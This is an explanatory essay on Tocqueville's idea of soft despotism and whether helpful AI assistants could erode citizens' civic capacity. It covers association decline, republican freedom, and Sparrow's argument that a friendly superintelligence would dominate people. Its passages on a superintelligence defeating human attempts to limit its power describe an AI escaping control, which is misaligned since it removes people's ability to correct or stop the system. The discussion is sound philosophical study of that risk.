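# Could benevolent AI assistance produce a soft despotism over citizens?

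## What did Tocqueville mean by soft despotism?

Soft despotism is a condition in which a mild power that provides for people leaves them comfortable and formally free but unpractised in governing themselves. The idea comes from Alexis de Tocqueville (1805–1859), a French magistrate. The French government sent him to the United States in 1831 to study prisons, and he used the journey to study democracy as well. He published *Democracy in America* in two volumes, in 1835 and 1840, and described the condition near the end of the second, in part 4, chapters 6 and 7. He had government offices in mind. Whether helpful artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about the same condition depends on which parts of his argument apply only to governments and which apply to anything that does people's work for them.

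### The name and the thing

Tocqueville never wrote "soft despotism". Barry Popik's online history of the phrase, *Soft Despotism*, found no instance of it in *Democracy in America*. The earliest link to Tocqueville he found is in Leo Strauss and Joseph Cropsey's *History of Political Philosophy* (1963), where "soft" is in quotation marks. The phrase also appears in an 1833 novel by Edward Bulwer-Lytton, but in a passage about being in love. It is not known who coined the label, and someone may have applied it to Tocqueville before 1963.

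The term "soft despotism" has since become partisan. In Rahe, Ceaser and West's *Soft Despotism, Democracy's Drift* (2009), a discussion at the conservative Heritage Foundation, the historian Paul Rahe uses it to criticise the growth of the American federal government. Some of the text supports this use. But Halikias (2025), in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination*, points out that Tocqueville's real contrast is between local, human institutions and centralised, tutelary ones, and that he worried about what markets and factories, as well as states, did to people.

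Tocqueville's own terms were "administrative despotism" and "tutelary power", and the first bothered him. In *Democracy in America*, he complained that the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit, and said that because the thing was new and he could not name it, he would have to define it. The Online Library of Liberty's edition of the book, which prints his drafts with the text, includes a note in which he calls "despotism" an "unfortunate" word because its old meaning did not match the one he wanted to give it.

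Despotism in the older sense was the rule of a Roman emperor, who could take a man's property or life on a whim but left most provinces to run themselves and had little control over daily life. His tyranny was severe, but it fell on few people. In a democratic age Tocqueville expected roughly the reverse, a power that would reach everybody in small things and "degrade men without tormenting them". He had warned of a return of the Caesars in the 1835 volume, but in a draft of March 1838, which the Online Library of Liberty prints, he dismissed that picture as "declamatory, common, hackneyed and false". He now pictured a society "asleep rather than chained", run like a mixture of college, seminary and regiment.

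In the published chapter, Tocqueville describes a crowd of similar people, each absorbed in small pleasures and a stranger to the rest. A tutelary power stands above them (in French law, a *tuteur* is the guardian of a minor). It keeps them safe, foresees their needs, manages their main business and settles their inheritances. Tocqueville says it would be like a parent if its purpose were to bring people to adulthood, but it keeps them in childhood. This is more or less his whole complaint, as most of the services he lists are good to have. The rules seldom force anyone to act, but they constantly get in the way of people acting for themselves.

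The tutelary power works for people's happiness, but it is not simply kind, because it "chooses to be the sole agent and the only arbiter" of that happiness. A helper content to be one among several, or glad when people managed without it, would differ from what Tocqueville described.

Soft despotism also differs from the tyranny of the majority, the danger that worried him most in the first volume. There Tocqueville noted that nothing stopped American legislatures from carrying out their wishes quickly and with "irresistible power". A majority that knows what it wants can use such a legislature, or the pressure of opinion, against those who disagree. Soft despotism needs no active majority, and the majority sinks into it along with everyone else. City Journal's *The Bad and the Very Bad* ranks soft despotism as the worse of the two. Tocqueville came close to that ranking himself in a passage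 he left out of the published chapter, where he wrote that the "regular use" of social power was more to be feared than its tyranny. The two dangers are harder to separate in practice. Christine Henderson, whose reading Halikias takes up, finds both in the racial and sexual hierarchies that Tocqueville saw in America.

### How a free people gets there

The chain of causes begins with what Tocqueville called equality of conditions. He meant that nobody inherits a fixed rank, not that everyone has equal wealth, so a servant can hope to end up richer than the master. Halikias adds that people can go on believing they are equals, and treating one another that way, even where real inequality has become entrenched.

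Tocqueville thought democracy more just than aristocracy, but aristocracy's fixed ranks had tied people together, since almost everyone had a patron above him and somebody below whose help he could claim. Aristocracy, as Tocqueville puts it, made a chain of the whole community from peasant to king, and democracy severs every link. Individualism follows, by which he meant withdrawal from public life into a small circle of family and friends. He called it "a mature and calm feeling" and distinguished it from selfishness, a passion as old as the world. He thought individualism rested mostly on a mistake made by people with enough money and schooling to meet their own wants, who conclude that they owe nobody anything and that their fate is in their own hands.

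For Tocqueville, this withdrawal leaves people weak. Someone with no patron, clan or class to call on can live independently until trouble comes, and is then helpless. One household can't build a road, set up a school or take on a powerful neighbour alone, and the other households have withdrawn too.

So the isolated person appeals to the one body that looks big enough to help. In a draft reproduced by the Online Library of Liberty, Tocqueville wrote that private affairs take up all of democratic citizens' time and common business tires them, and then "the sovereign power appears and unburdens them". He cautioned against supposing that it means to oppress them, since it is relieving them. In this version, citizens give up their rights without being forced to. Their taste for comfort keeps them away from public business and makes them depend on whoever supplies the comfort.

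The last two links, loss of practice and deeper dependence, reinforce each other. When the central power takes over a matter, citizens no longer need to settle it among themselves. Tocqueville wrote that this makes free choice "less useful and less frequent". It becomes less useful because people have little reason to do a job themselves once somebody else does it reliably, and they lose the habit even though nobody has forbidden it. Ballingall (2019), in *Working at the Same Time to Animate and to Restrain*, describes the loop: people neglect the art of association, call in the state to make up for it, and end up more isolated and weaker than before. They are then less able to manage the next difficulty alone. Tocqueville made a similar case against permanent public poor relief.

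Tocqueville's argument that weak individuals will turn to the state has a gap, because they could turn to their neighbours instead. He knew this, since his remedy consists almost entirely of citizens helping one another. He also says outright that he does not think the dangers insurmountable, so he is describing a tendency rather than an inevitable outcome.

In his drafts, Tocqueville also debated whether a quiet despotism could last, or whether a country without established free institutions would swing for ever between despotism and anarchy. He favored the first view. But he admitted that he dwelt on anarchy partly for tactical reasons, because his contemporaries feared disorder much more than servitude and a warning about it would affect them more.

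### France as the test case

Tocqueville's historical example was France. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he argued that the kings had built the centralised French state and that the Revolution took it over and strengthened it. Halikias explains that the crown stripped the lords of their political authority, left them their economic privileges, and took on responsibility for the peasants' welfare. A lord who had once owed aid to the poor on his land became a landlord who collected dues. The eighteenth-century peasant had escaped the "petty feudal despots" of the past, but Tocqueville thought he lived in an isolation perhaps without parallel anywhere. Arthur Goldhammer, who has translated *Democracy in America*, discusses the same history in Goldhammer and Welch's *Tocqueville for Troubled Times* (2021). He says that a stable order needed a centre, a people, and bodies in between,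 and that the old regime fell after the centre had pulled the nobility away from its local roots and towards itself.

France only partly fits Tocqueville's theory. The French of 1789 and 1830 did not behave like a flock of timid animals. Tocqueville saw this difficulty and answered that two revolutions were happening at once, one bringing down dynasties and the other expanding the administration. The same men who "trample kings underfoot", he wrote, bow without resistance to "the slightest will of a clerk". This answer explains centralisation well, but it supports his claim about character less well, because people who can bring down a monarchy have evidently kept some capacity to act together, even if they have never run a town.

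### Why elections do not cure it

Tocqueville thought citizens could elect their guardians and still be dependent on them. In his view, his contemporaries wanted both to be led and to stay free, so they had devised an elected power that would provide for all their needs. They consoled themselves for living under guardians with the thought that they had chosen them. He believed that voting interrupted their dependence only long enough for them to choose a master.

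Tocqueville objected partly because voting is rare and brief, while small matters come up every day, and he believed that people keep or lose the use of their will in those small matters. He suggested that if only one could be secured, liberty in everyday details would matter more than liberty in great affairs of state. He also expected people who had given up the habit of directing themselves to choose their rulers badly. He found it absurd that centralised democracies judged citizens unfit to manage local business, where good sense is enough, and then handed them the fate of the whole state, making them "more than kings, and less than men".

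And changing the people at the top does not change what the offices do. In a draft of May 1838, in the Online Library of Liberty's notes, he remarked that the man or class running the administrative machine can change without the machine changing. In the published chapter he says that who the master is matters less to him than the obedience. (Republican philosophers have since developed a related idea, domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere that one does not control.)

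Tocqueville still saw value in elections. He called an elected guardian "infinitely preferable" to an unaccountable one, and less degrading, since citizens can at least imagine that they are obeying themselves. But he thought a constitution that was republican at the head and monarchical everywhere else was a short-lived monster. He expected it to end either in freer institutions or in submission to a single master.

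Much of Tocqueville's argument rests on his claim that people learn to manage large affairs by practicing on small ones, and that voting alone gives them too little practice to matter. He asserts this with great confidence and supports it with observation and examples, but he offers nothing a modern reader would call a test.

### What held it off in America

Tocqueville thought that equality tended to draw citizens into private life, but that Americans had avoided this even though their conditions were more equal than those in France. He credited this first to local self-government, for which his model was the New England township, with its meeting and rotating offices. He observed that it is hard to interest a man in the destiny of the state, but if someone proposes to run a road across the end of his estate, he sees at once how a small public matter affects his largest private ones. He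 has to talk to his neighbours because he needs their support, and he finds that he must sometimes support them in return.

According to Goldhammer, Tocqueville never attended a town meeting and took his picture of the township from *The Town Officer*, a book Jared Sparks gave him at Harvard. Goldhammer also disputes the usual view of what the township was for. In his reading, local office was chiefly a lesson in limits. It taught people about trade-offs, procedure, and how little one person's will can achieve, so that they would not demand too direct a hand in national decisions. If Goldhammer is right, a people that stops governing itself locally loses a sense of proportion as much as a set of skills.

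Tocqueville had made a similar argument about the jury in the first volume. He called it a free school, always open, where ordinary people learn their rights and get used to judging others as they would want to be judged. He said he did not know whether juries helped litigants, but he was sure they benefited the jurors. He valued juries most in civil cases, because anyone might one day face a civil suit.

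Associations, meaning groups that people form and run themselves for a shared purpose, did the work that great lords had done in an aristocracy. The government would lead a new undertaking in France, and a great lord would lead one in England, but Americans formed an association. Tocqueville's examples range from festivals and inns to hospitals and schools. An association is also hard to bully. Tocqueville likens it to a powerful and enlightened citizen who protects everybody's liberty by defending his own. He saw two ways this could go wrong. The first was that a state that licensed associations would soon want to supervise them, and people who had combined to escape dependence would find themselves still dependent. The second worry came later, in the assembly of 1848, when he sat across from an organised radical faction whose members seemed to him to have read nothing but newspapers. The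 danger, as Goldhammer remarks, is that an association strong enough to resist the central power may be strong enough to capture it.

In chapter 7, Tocqueville adds other protections to which he attached great weight. He called a free press the chief democratic instrument of freedom, because it lets an isolated person appeal to the whole nation. He valued courts because a judge must answer even the humblest complainant, though only when the complainant comes and asks. He also defended legal forms, the procedures and formalities that irritate democratic peoples because they want things quickly. He thought the slowness of these forms was their merit, because it holds back the strong and gives the weak time to look about them. A people therefore needs them more as its government becomes more active and its citizens less so.

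Tocqueville thought all this rested on mores, the habits of heart and mind that people bring to public life, and he considered them more important than laws. Religion was a large part of these mores. Ballingall argues that Tocqueville wanted citizens proud enough to act and humble enough to accept some authority, but suspects he was less hopeful about this combination than he let his readers believe.

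Most adults in the America Tocqueville visited were shut out of the self-government he admired. Enslaved people had no part in it, and free Black Americans had very little, even in the North. Women could neither vote nor sit on juries. The federal government was driving Native nations off their land during his visit. Tocqueville wrote at length about slavery and the fate of Native peoples, but scholars disagree about how far he saw that racial hierarchy was part of the system he was praising. Halikias limits his study to free white men, as the group to whom the ideology of equality most clearly applied. These exclusions don't refute the claim that people become citizens by practicing self-government, but Tocqueville's evidence for it comes from a minority, many of whom had time for meetings because other people were doing the work at home or in the fields.

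### Assistants, agents and benevolent assistance

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions, gives advice or drafts text on request. People ask assistants to explain a diagnosis, compare insurance policies, summarise a planning notice, help with homework or write a complaint to the council. A system that carries out tasks itself is an AI agent. Agents operate a web browser or a whole computer, fill in forms, make bookings, and write and test software, sometimes working for hours on a single instruction.

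Benevolent assistance is help that serves the user's wishes or interests without deceiving or coercing anyone. The Tocquevillian worry is about help that meets this standard, though plenty of AI help does not. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to object to a rent increase, and it writes an accurate, well-argued letter that gets the increase withdrawn. This help is benevolent even if the tenant could have written the letter, and even if the tenant never learns that the family upstairs had the same increase.

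## How could helpful AI set the same process going?

The tenant whose assistant wrote the successful letter has no reason to complain. But two households that might have knocked on each other's doors about the same rent increase have not met. The Tocquevillian worry about AI is that a great many episodes like this, each of them harmless or good, could add up to soft despotism. The argument breaks into five claims:

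1. People delegate thinking to AI as well as chores, including the work of deciding what the question is.
2. They need neighbours, colleagues and associations less, because an assistant supplies help that used to come from other people.
3. Their civic capacity, meaning the skills, habits and ties that let people judge public questions and act on them together, falls from disuse.
4. Public institutions that run on AI stop relying on citizens, and so have less reason to keep them capable.
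5. The loss is hard to notice while it happens and hard to reverse afterwards.

Delegated thinking and weaker ties are separate causes of lost capacity, and either might be enough. Institutions could also stop relying on citizens who are still capable, which would be bad but would not be soft despotism. If people noticed the loss early and could easily undo it, there would be much less to worry about.

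AI also helps fill a gap in Tocqueville's version, which leaves unclear why weak individuals turn to the state when they could turn to their neighbours. An assistant answers at midnight, costs very little and leaves the user owing nobody a favour, so someone might well try it before asking a neighbour. The process could therefore start among people who are not isolated.

### Delegated thinking

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists and funds AI prototypes, published two essays in 2026 that make much of this case. One of them, *Greatness and the Machine*, is a lecture that Brendan McCord gave that June. Its main example is Elena, an invented journalist in her mid-thirties. She starts by using an assistant to summarise long documents and sharpen her interview questions, and before long she uses it by default. She files faster than ever, her editor is delighted, and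 she has never felt more independent. But she no longer finds her own way to a story, and because her rivals consult the same system, they all arrive at much the same view and nobody writes the piece that would have challenged it.

McCord uses Elena's example to distinguish agency, which is getting things done, from autonomy, which is the capacity to author one's own reasoning. Autonomy means framing the question, weighing what matters and owning the judgement. Elena has gained agency but lost most of her autonomy. The usual measures of whether an assistant helps, such as speed, output and satisfaction, track agency, so they could all rise while autonomy fell.

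In Elena's story, she loses her autonomy and the public loses a range of views, but these losses need not occur together. Journalists who relied on very different AI systems could all lose their autonomy and still disagree in print. McCord links the two losses because he thinks AI combines soft despotism with Tocqueville's other fear, the tyranny of the majority, into one private power over what people do and think. That seems plausible if most people use a few similar systems, and much less plausible otherwise.

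McCord considers the obvious objection that his argument would make every teacher a tyrant, since parents, teachers and traditions also reach people first and shape what they think. He replies that a good teacher sets questions to prepare pupils to set their own, whereas a tutelary power is content for people to need it forever. Tocqueville distinguished his guardian from a parent in the same way.

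This is right about teachers, but it relies heavily on the helper's intentions. A kind teacher who always supplies the answer leaves the class as helpless as a scheming one would. Many helpers are also happy to keep customers for life, and no one calls them despots. Most people never learn to do their accountant's job, for example, and are no worse off. Help seems to become a problem when it leaves people unable to do something they cannot safely hand over, which on the Tocquevillian view includes judging public questions.

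So heavy use of AI doesn't by itself show that people are delegating their thinking. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, cites a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which found that people open far fewer links when Google puts an AI summary above its search results, and often stop searching there. But someone who only wanted a museum's opening hours hasn't delegated any thinking worth keeping. Better evidence would come from following the same people for a year or two to see whether their requests shift from "shorten this" to "what should I think about this". The study would also need to check whether they make such requests about public questions, and whether they can still give their own reasons for the answers they adopt. If most people form a view first and use the assistant to check it, the claim that they are delegating their thinking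 fails.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI in public debate, but warns that citizens who let AI form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and be less able to reason independently.

### Needing other people less

There is already some evidence that AI assistants displace small requests for help between people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that people became less lonely and interacted more with others when they stopped using AI assistants. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of asking an assistant. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using AI for work tasks lowered people's intention to seek help from colleagues, most of all for brainstorming, though the effect may be weaker in workspaces where colleagues share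 an AI. This finding concerns intentions, which may not match behaviour. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that a preference for frictionless, one-sided exchanges could weaken norms of reciprocity across a society, but acknowledges that AI can also relieve social anxiety and help people who lack social skills.

Asking a sister for a recipe is very different from joining a tenants' union, but the work of the American economist Mancur Olson connects private favours to public action. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he asked why anyone supports a large group that campaigns for a common benefit. One member's dues hardly change the odds of success, and the member enjoys the benefit anyway if the others win it. A self-interested person would therefore let the others pay (economists call this free riding), and the group would never form. Yet unions, farmers' organisations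 and doctors' associations existed.

Olson noticed that the large economic groups with strong lobbies all served another purpose, and that their lobbying was a by-product of it. People joined for what he called a selective incentive, something that depends on membership, and their dues paid for the lobbying. The American Medical Association offered doctors technical journals and help with malpractice suits, and one doctor who lost his membership after founding a cooperative hospital also lost his insurance. Selective incentives can also be compulsory. In Olson's account, American unions became stable only once they concentrated on bargaining with employers, who could make membership a condition of the job.

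Groups that attract people by offering benefits can lose some of their appeal if someone else starts supplying those benefits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains, early unions attracted members with cheap group insurance that workers could not buy elsewhere, and union membership became less appealing when employers insured their own staff. An AI assistant could likewise make a residents' association less appealing to people who join for help with forms and letters.

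The following numbers are invented. A hundred households each have a complaint against the same landlord, and solving it is worth 10 to the household. Joining the tenants' association costs 6 in dues and evenings. The association solves each member's complaint and, with enough members, also wins a safer entrance to the building, worth 8 to every household whether or not it joined. An AI assistant solves the complaint at a cost of 1 but does nothing about the entrance. One household's decision to join doesn't affect whether the association wins the entrance.

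| What a household does | If nearly all the others join | If none of the others join |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the association | 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Does nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Uses the AI assistant | 10 + 8 − 1 = 17 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Before the assistant is available, joining beats doing nothing by 4 whatever the others do, so every household joins and nets 12. They join to get their complaints solved, and the entrance comes as a by-product. Once the assistant is available, using it beats joining by 5, again whatever the others do. The first household to switch nets 17, but the other ninety-nine have the same reason to switch, and once they all have, each nets 9. Their combined net falls from 1,200 to 900, even though every household chose sensibly and the assistant did exactly what they asked.

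Whether the households lose anything depends on the value of the shared good. If the entrance is worth *G* to each household, each ends up with 10 + *G* − 6, or 4 + *G*, when everyone joins the association, and with 9 when everyone uses the assistant. They are worse off with the assistant only if *G* is more than 5, the amount each saves by paying 1 instead of 6. If the entrance were worth 3, each would end up with 7 through the association and 9 through the assistant, and on these numbers they would be right to let the association fold.

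AI can also reverse the result by making it easy to join. Suppose it takes over the association's minutes, mailings and scheduling, and the burden of membership drops from 6 to 0.5. Joining is now less of a burden than using the assistant alone, and each household nets 17.5, more than the lone defector's 17. A drop to only 3 would not be enough, because members would net 15 but each could still gain 2 by leaving. The association would still collapse, and the households would lose more from its collapse than they would have at 6.

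AI may make it easier for people to join with others. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, argues that AI is making it far easier to find people to work with, negotiate terms and enforce agreements. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect AI agents to make such tasks easier in markets, though with new frictions such as congestion, and they treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. But joining with others has to become easier than acting alone, and AI is making acting alone easier too.

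The example also assumes that no household thinks its own membership matters. If the association needed all hundred, each household would know that it would save 5 but lose 8 by leaving, and would stay as long as it trusted the others to stay. Olson limited the by-product theory to large groups for a similar reason, since small groups can often manage without selective incentives.

Economists have also argued about whether a by-product group can survive competition, because a rival that does no lobbying can sell the same service for less. *Monopolistic Competition and Public Good Provision with By‐Product Firms* (Pecorino, 2013) recounts Posnett and Sandler's result that in a perfectly competitive market, where every seller offers the same thing, such a group does no better than it would by asking for donations. But *Can by-product lobbying firms compete?* (Pecorino, 2001) showed that when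 sellers' products differ somewhat, the group can earn enough to lobby more than donations would allow, even if profit-making rivals are free to enter. A tenants' association is therefore most threatened by an assistant whose help is similar to its own and just as good. It is less threatened if the assistant offers a well-written letter while the association offers a caseworker who knows the landlord and comes to the hearing.

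People also join groups for reasons that have little to do with services. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, whose members probably had no personal stake in the death penalty. In *Tocqueville and Technology*, the Cosmos Institute's collection of winning contest essays, a writer using the name A. E. Snow points out that removing the players from a chess club would not make it more efficient, since their playing is the club's activity. In the invented building, a household that valued its enjoyment of the association's meetings at more than 5 would keep going to them.

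This suggests a better test than counting conversations. If AI weakens associations by supplying private help, then as AI spreads, groups that attract members with advice, form-filling or group insurance should lose them faster than choirs, chess clubs and campaigns that people join out of conviction. If the service groups hold steady, or grow because AI has made them cheaper to run, then at least the by-product version of the claim is wrong.

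### What taking part does to people

The sums above leave out anything the households learn by running an association, such as how to chair a meeting or lose a vote. The other essay, the Cosmos Institute's unsigned *Politics Cannot be Simulated*, is about that learning. It distinguishes two purposes of civic life. Aggregation collects people's preferences and turns them into a decision, so citizens matter as sources of information. Formation changes citizens through taking part, so a meeting matters mainly for its effect on the people who attend.

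The essay's model is Athens, where the Assembly met about forty times a year and a lottery filled the Council of Five Hundred, which ran the state's daily business. Citizens were only about a tenth of the population, but most of them served a year on the Council. A handful of professional administrators could have made decisions much faster, and the essay concludes that the system existed to produce citizens. That conclusion seems too strong, since lotteries and short terms also kept any one faction from holding on to power.

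On this account, modern states gave up most of the work of forming citizens in order to operate at scale. John Stuart Mill hoped that juries and local office would still teach private citizens to weigh interests other than their own, but the essay argues that aggregating people's views has steadily displaced that education. It expects AI to entrench the change. Drawing on a survey by Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali, it lists tools that summarise public comments, draft statements most people can accept, stand in for a voter by predicting their preferences, or lead a discussion. It treats all of these as better ways of collecting opinion, which don't give people the experience of running something together. That description may not fit the discussion leader, because people who argue with one another under an AI chair get some civic practice. The essay argues that no AI system can itself form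 citizens, though it accepts that one might make taking part easier.

Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a related criticism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*. Much of the debate about AI and democracy starts from the model of citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. In their view, this model treats citizens as disinterested individuals exchanging reasons, and groups only as a temporary way of aggregating them.

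*Politics Cannot be Simulated* also claims that nobody has to choose between good decisions and good citizens, because the same practice produces both. But self-government may well make people more capable without making them wise or kind. The essay itself mentions that the citizens of Athens, who had long practice in governing themselves, voted to slaughter the people of Mytilene and put their own generals to death after the battle of Arginusae.

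To find out whether civic capacity falls from disuse, researchers would have to test people without the assistant, on tasks such as following a dispute over a planning application or getting a dozen strangers to agree on a plan. They would also need to know how the same people did before they started using it, because people with weaker skills may use AI more to begin with. McCord adds the complication that the people who use AI best today learned to read, argue and judge before it existed. He compares them to a secular age living on the moral capital of the faith it has abandoned.

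If he is right, studies of today's adults will understate the harm. But this also makes the argument hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute every reassuring result to the inheritance. Comparing people who grew up with assistants to people who first used them as adults would help, although the two groups differ in many other ways. Comparing schools or towns that adopted AI at different times would be fairer. If young people in the places that adopted it early manage as well without AI as those in the places that adopted it later, it would be hard to argue that disuse does much damage.

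### Institutions with less need of citizens

Tocqueville's guardians preferred docile citizens, but according to Snow's essay, a tutelary state still needs its people to work, vote, administer and fight, so it can't let them become too helpless. If AI can do enough of those jobs, people become unnecessary rather than childlike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the related point that consultations and protests may lose force as a state depends less on human cooperation.

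Evidence for this would come from public bodies that cut hearings, lay members and consultations after adopting AI, and where citizens' objections then changed fewer decisions than before. A council that used its savings from AI to hear more people would count against the claim.

Snow also sees an opportunity. If neither the state nor the market has much need to shape people, parishes, crafts and clubs could do so instead, while the state protects them all without taking part in any. This depends on people still having the habit of joining groups, which the rest of the argument puts in doubt.

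### Noticing the loss and undoing it

Citizens already delegate lawmaking to representatives. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that this is safe because journalism, courts, opposition parties and associations preserve citizens' ability to understand, criticise and replace those representatives. It calls what happens when such supports decay "capacity dissolution". The harm may never appear as a single bad decision, so an official who checks each decision for accuracy and bias could find nothing wrong for years.

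Elena's confidence suggests a way to test whether people would notice the loss. Researchers could ask regular users how well they would manage alone and then have them try. The loss is hidden if performance drops while confidence stays the same, but not if people judge their own decline correctly and start practising again.

There is little evidence on whether citizens could regain civic agency after losing it. Sorota compares civic agency to a muscle that wastes away, but muscles usually recover with exercise, so the comparison does not fully support the argument. Sorota's historical example is the Soviet Union, where many citizens had lost the habit of deliberation and compromise and struggled to take part constructively after Mikhail Gorbachev opened up public life in the 1980s. But they had also lived through decades of repression, and fear may explain their difficulty as much as lack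 of practice.

More encouragingly, though on a small scale, some participants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* went back to asking family and colleagues for help after giving up their assistants. They presumably had people to go back to and remembered how to ask. An association that folded ten years ago is harder to revive, and so is an office whose clerks, as Sorota puts it, seldom overrule the machine partly because they have forgotten how. Useful cases to study would be long outages and towns that drop an AI system after years of using it. If residents and officials could resume the work within a few weeks, that would be strong evidence against a lasting loss.

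## Can people be unfree under a power that treats them well?

Tocqueville worried about people losing an ability. Civic republicans object to kind power even if people keep all their abilities. They hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even someone who never does and never means to. (Their tradition runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the English, American and French revolutions, and is unrelated to the US Republican Party.) If they are right, a sufficiently powerful AI would make people unfree as soon as it arrived, however well it treated them.

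### The doorkeeper

On the more familiar view, freedom is non-interference, and people are free to the extent that nobody gets in their way. Isaiah Berlin, who gave this view its best-known modern statement, compared a person's options to doors and wanted all of them open, even those the person had no wish to go through. If freedom only meant getting what one wants, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison, and the subjects of a soft despotism could become free by learning to enjoy their condition. We therefore can't tell from their contentment whether they are free.

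Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton and the leading modern defender of republican freedom, thinks people can be unfree even when all their options are open. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares options to doors and imagines a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Even if someone walked through whichever doors they liked all their life, Pettit thinks they would be unfree, because they could do so only with the doorkeeper's permission. He calls his alternative "freedom as non-domination", which means that no one has this kind of power over a person's choices.

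In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, he says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other would otherwise be able to make. Interference includes taking an option away, attaching a penalty to it, or misrepresenting it, so deceit and manipulation count, but an offer that someone can turn down does not.

A power is arbitrary if its holder can use it or not as they please, and nothing forces them to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. The word is easily misread as "capricious" or "unreasonable". Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled". *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) repeats one of Pettit's examples. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at a day's notice. The friend interferes with the man's drinking,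 but on the man's terms, so this isn't domination. It would be domination if the friend kept the key back out of private concern for the man's health.

The last part of the definition limits what counts as domination. Pettit cares mainly about what he calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and changing jobs. A stranger who could take the last seat in a café does not dominate anyone, because choosing a seat is not one of these liberties.

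Pettit's central example is the Roman slave with a kindly master. The master may let the slave do anything, but only for as long as the master stays kind. Pettit says the same of an employer who can fire workers at will but never has, and of a good-natured husband whose wife has no legal protection against him.

Feminist critics object that this view makes all care look suspect. A nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, but it seems odd to call the nurse a tyrant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports Eva Feder Kittay's alternative, that unequal power is domination only when someone abuses it. But Victoria Costa points out that a wife who escapes violence by flattering her husband would then not be dominated. A better test is what the carer could do without risking a penalty. Laws against abuse reduce domination in the home without making anyone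 less caring. On this reading, a helper can be much stronger than the person it helps without dominating them, so long as it has to answer for what it does.

By Pettit's test, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The test depends on people's reasons, not their feelings. A brave slave may stare down a master and still be a slave, and a timid person may cringe before someone who has no power over them.

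A government strong enough to protect citizens from one another is also strong enough to dominate them. Pettit's remedy is for citizens to share control of the government. Much of that control is contestation, which means challenging a decision in the courts, in the media or on the streets, with a real chance of changing it. Citizens also need elections and legal limits on what officials may do. Pettit's test for governments is whether people can put a decision that goes against them down to tough luck. Someone who learns that the state will build a prison near their house may be furious, but if they had the same share of control as everyone else, they need not conclude that the officials were hostile or indifferent to them. Pettit's account makes Tocqueville's complaint about elected guardians more exact, because citizens who can only vote cannot challenge what the guardians do between elections.

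### Why a friendly superintelligence would still be a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). The paper begins with a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970: if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that someone may build a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Many who fear such a system try to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow thinks success would still be disastrous, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. The machine could interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests, and under Pettit's definition that power is domination even if the machine only ever does good.

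Sparrow argues that a friendly machine could dominate people even if it interfered only in their interests, because a benevolent dictator who does the same is still a dictator. Power used for people's good is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

Sparrow sees some merit in having the machine consult people first and simply carry out what they decide, since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he says that power over free people must be "hostage to reason", by which he means that rulers must listen to reasons, and that citizens who aren't convinced by the rulers' own reasons must be able to stop them, in the end by overthrowing them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, in which case people could not make it keep consulting them.

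The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine that is guaranteed never to turn on people, which he admits pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that if the machine merely never wants to harm people, it still could if it wanted to, so they live at its mercy. To leave them free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He is unsure whether such a thing would count as an agent, and doubts that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also thinks that fixing its motives would be risky, because its idea of human interests might differ from people's own.

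Much depends on whether a machine merely never wants to do harm or is unable to want to. Pettit's theory is more favorable to the second kind of machine than Sparrow's tone suggests. Simpson notes that Pettit accepts an internal restraint if it disables the person, as a phobia does. A machine that could not form the wish to harm anyone seems closer to a person with a phobia than to a kindly master. So Sparrow's case against this machine rests mostly on his doubts about whether anyone could build it safely. Those doubts are serious, but they don't show that people would be unfree if someone did build it.

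Sparrow adds that people could not look such a machine in the eye, even figuratively, and would have good reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to whoever feeds them. He concludes that anyone who thinks research might produce a superintelligence has strong reason to halt that research, though he says he cannot judge how likely a superintelligence is.

### Would that be so bad?

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, reduces this argument to a few steps. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so they should not want one to exist. Luck tests the argument by asking whether the same reasoning shows that people should not want God to exist.

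The God in question need only be at least as powerful, knowing and good as the machine, and able to intervene in the world, even if God never does. Sparrow's points all seem to apply to this God. God's goodness does not give people control over God's power. God might consult them before flooding the world, but they couldn't remove God from power if they disagreed. They also couldn't look God in the eye as equals. Sparrow suspects that a being unable to want certain things is not really an agent, but believers usually think that God can't want evil and is still an agent. Luck adds that most humans are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun. So anyone who wants there to be a God, believer or not, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

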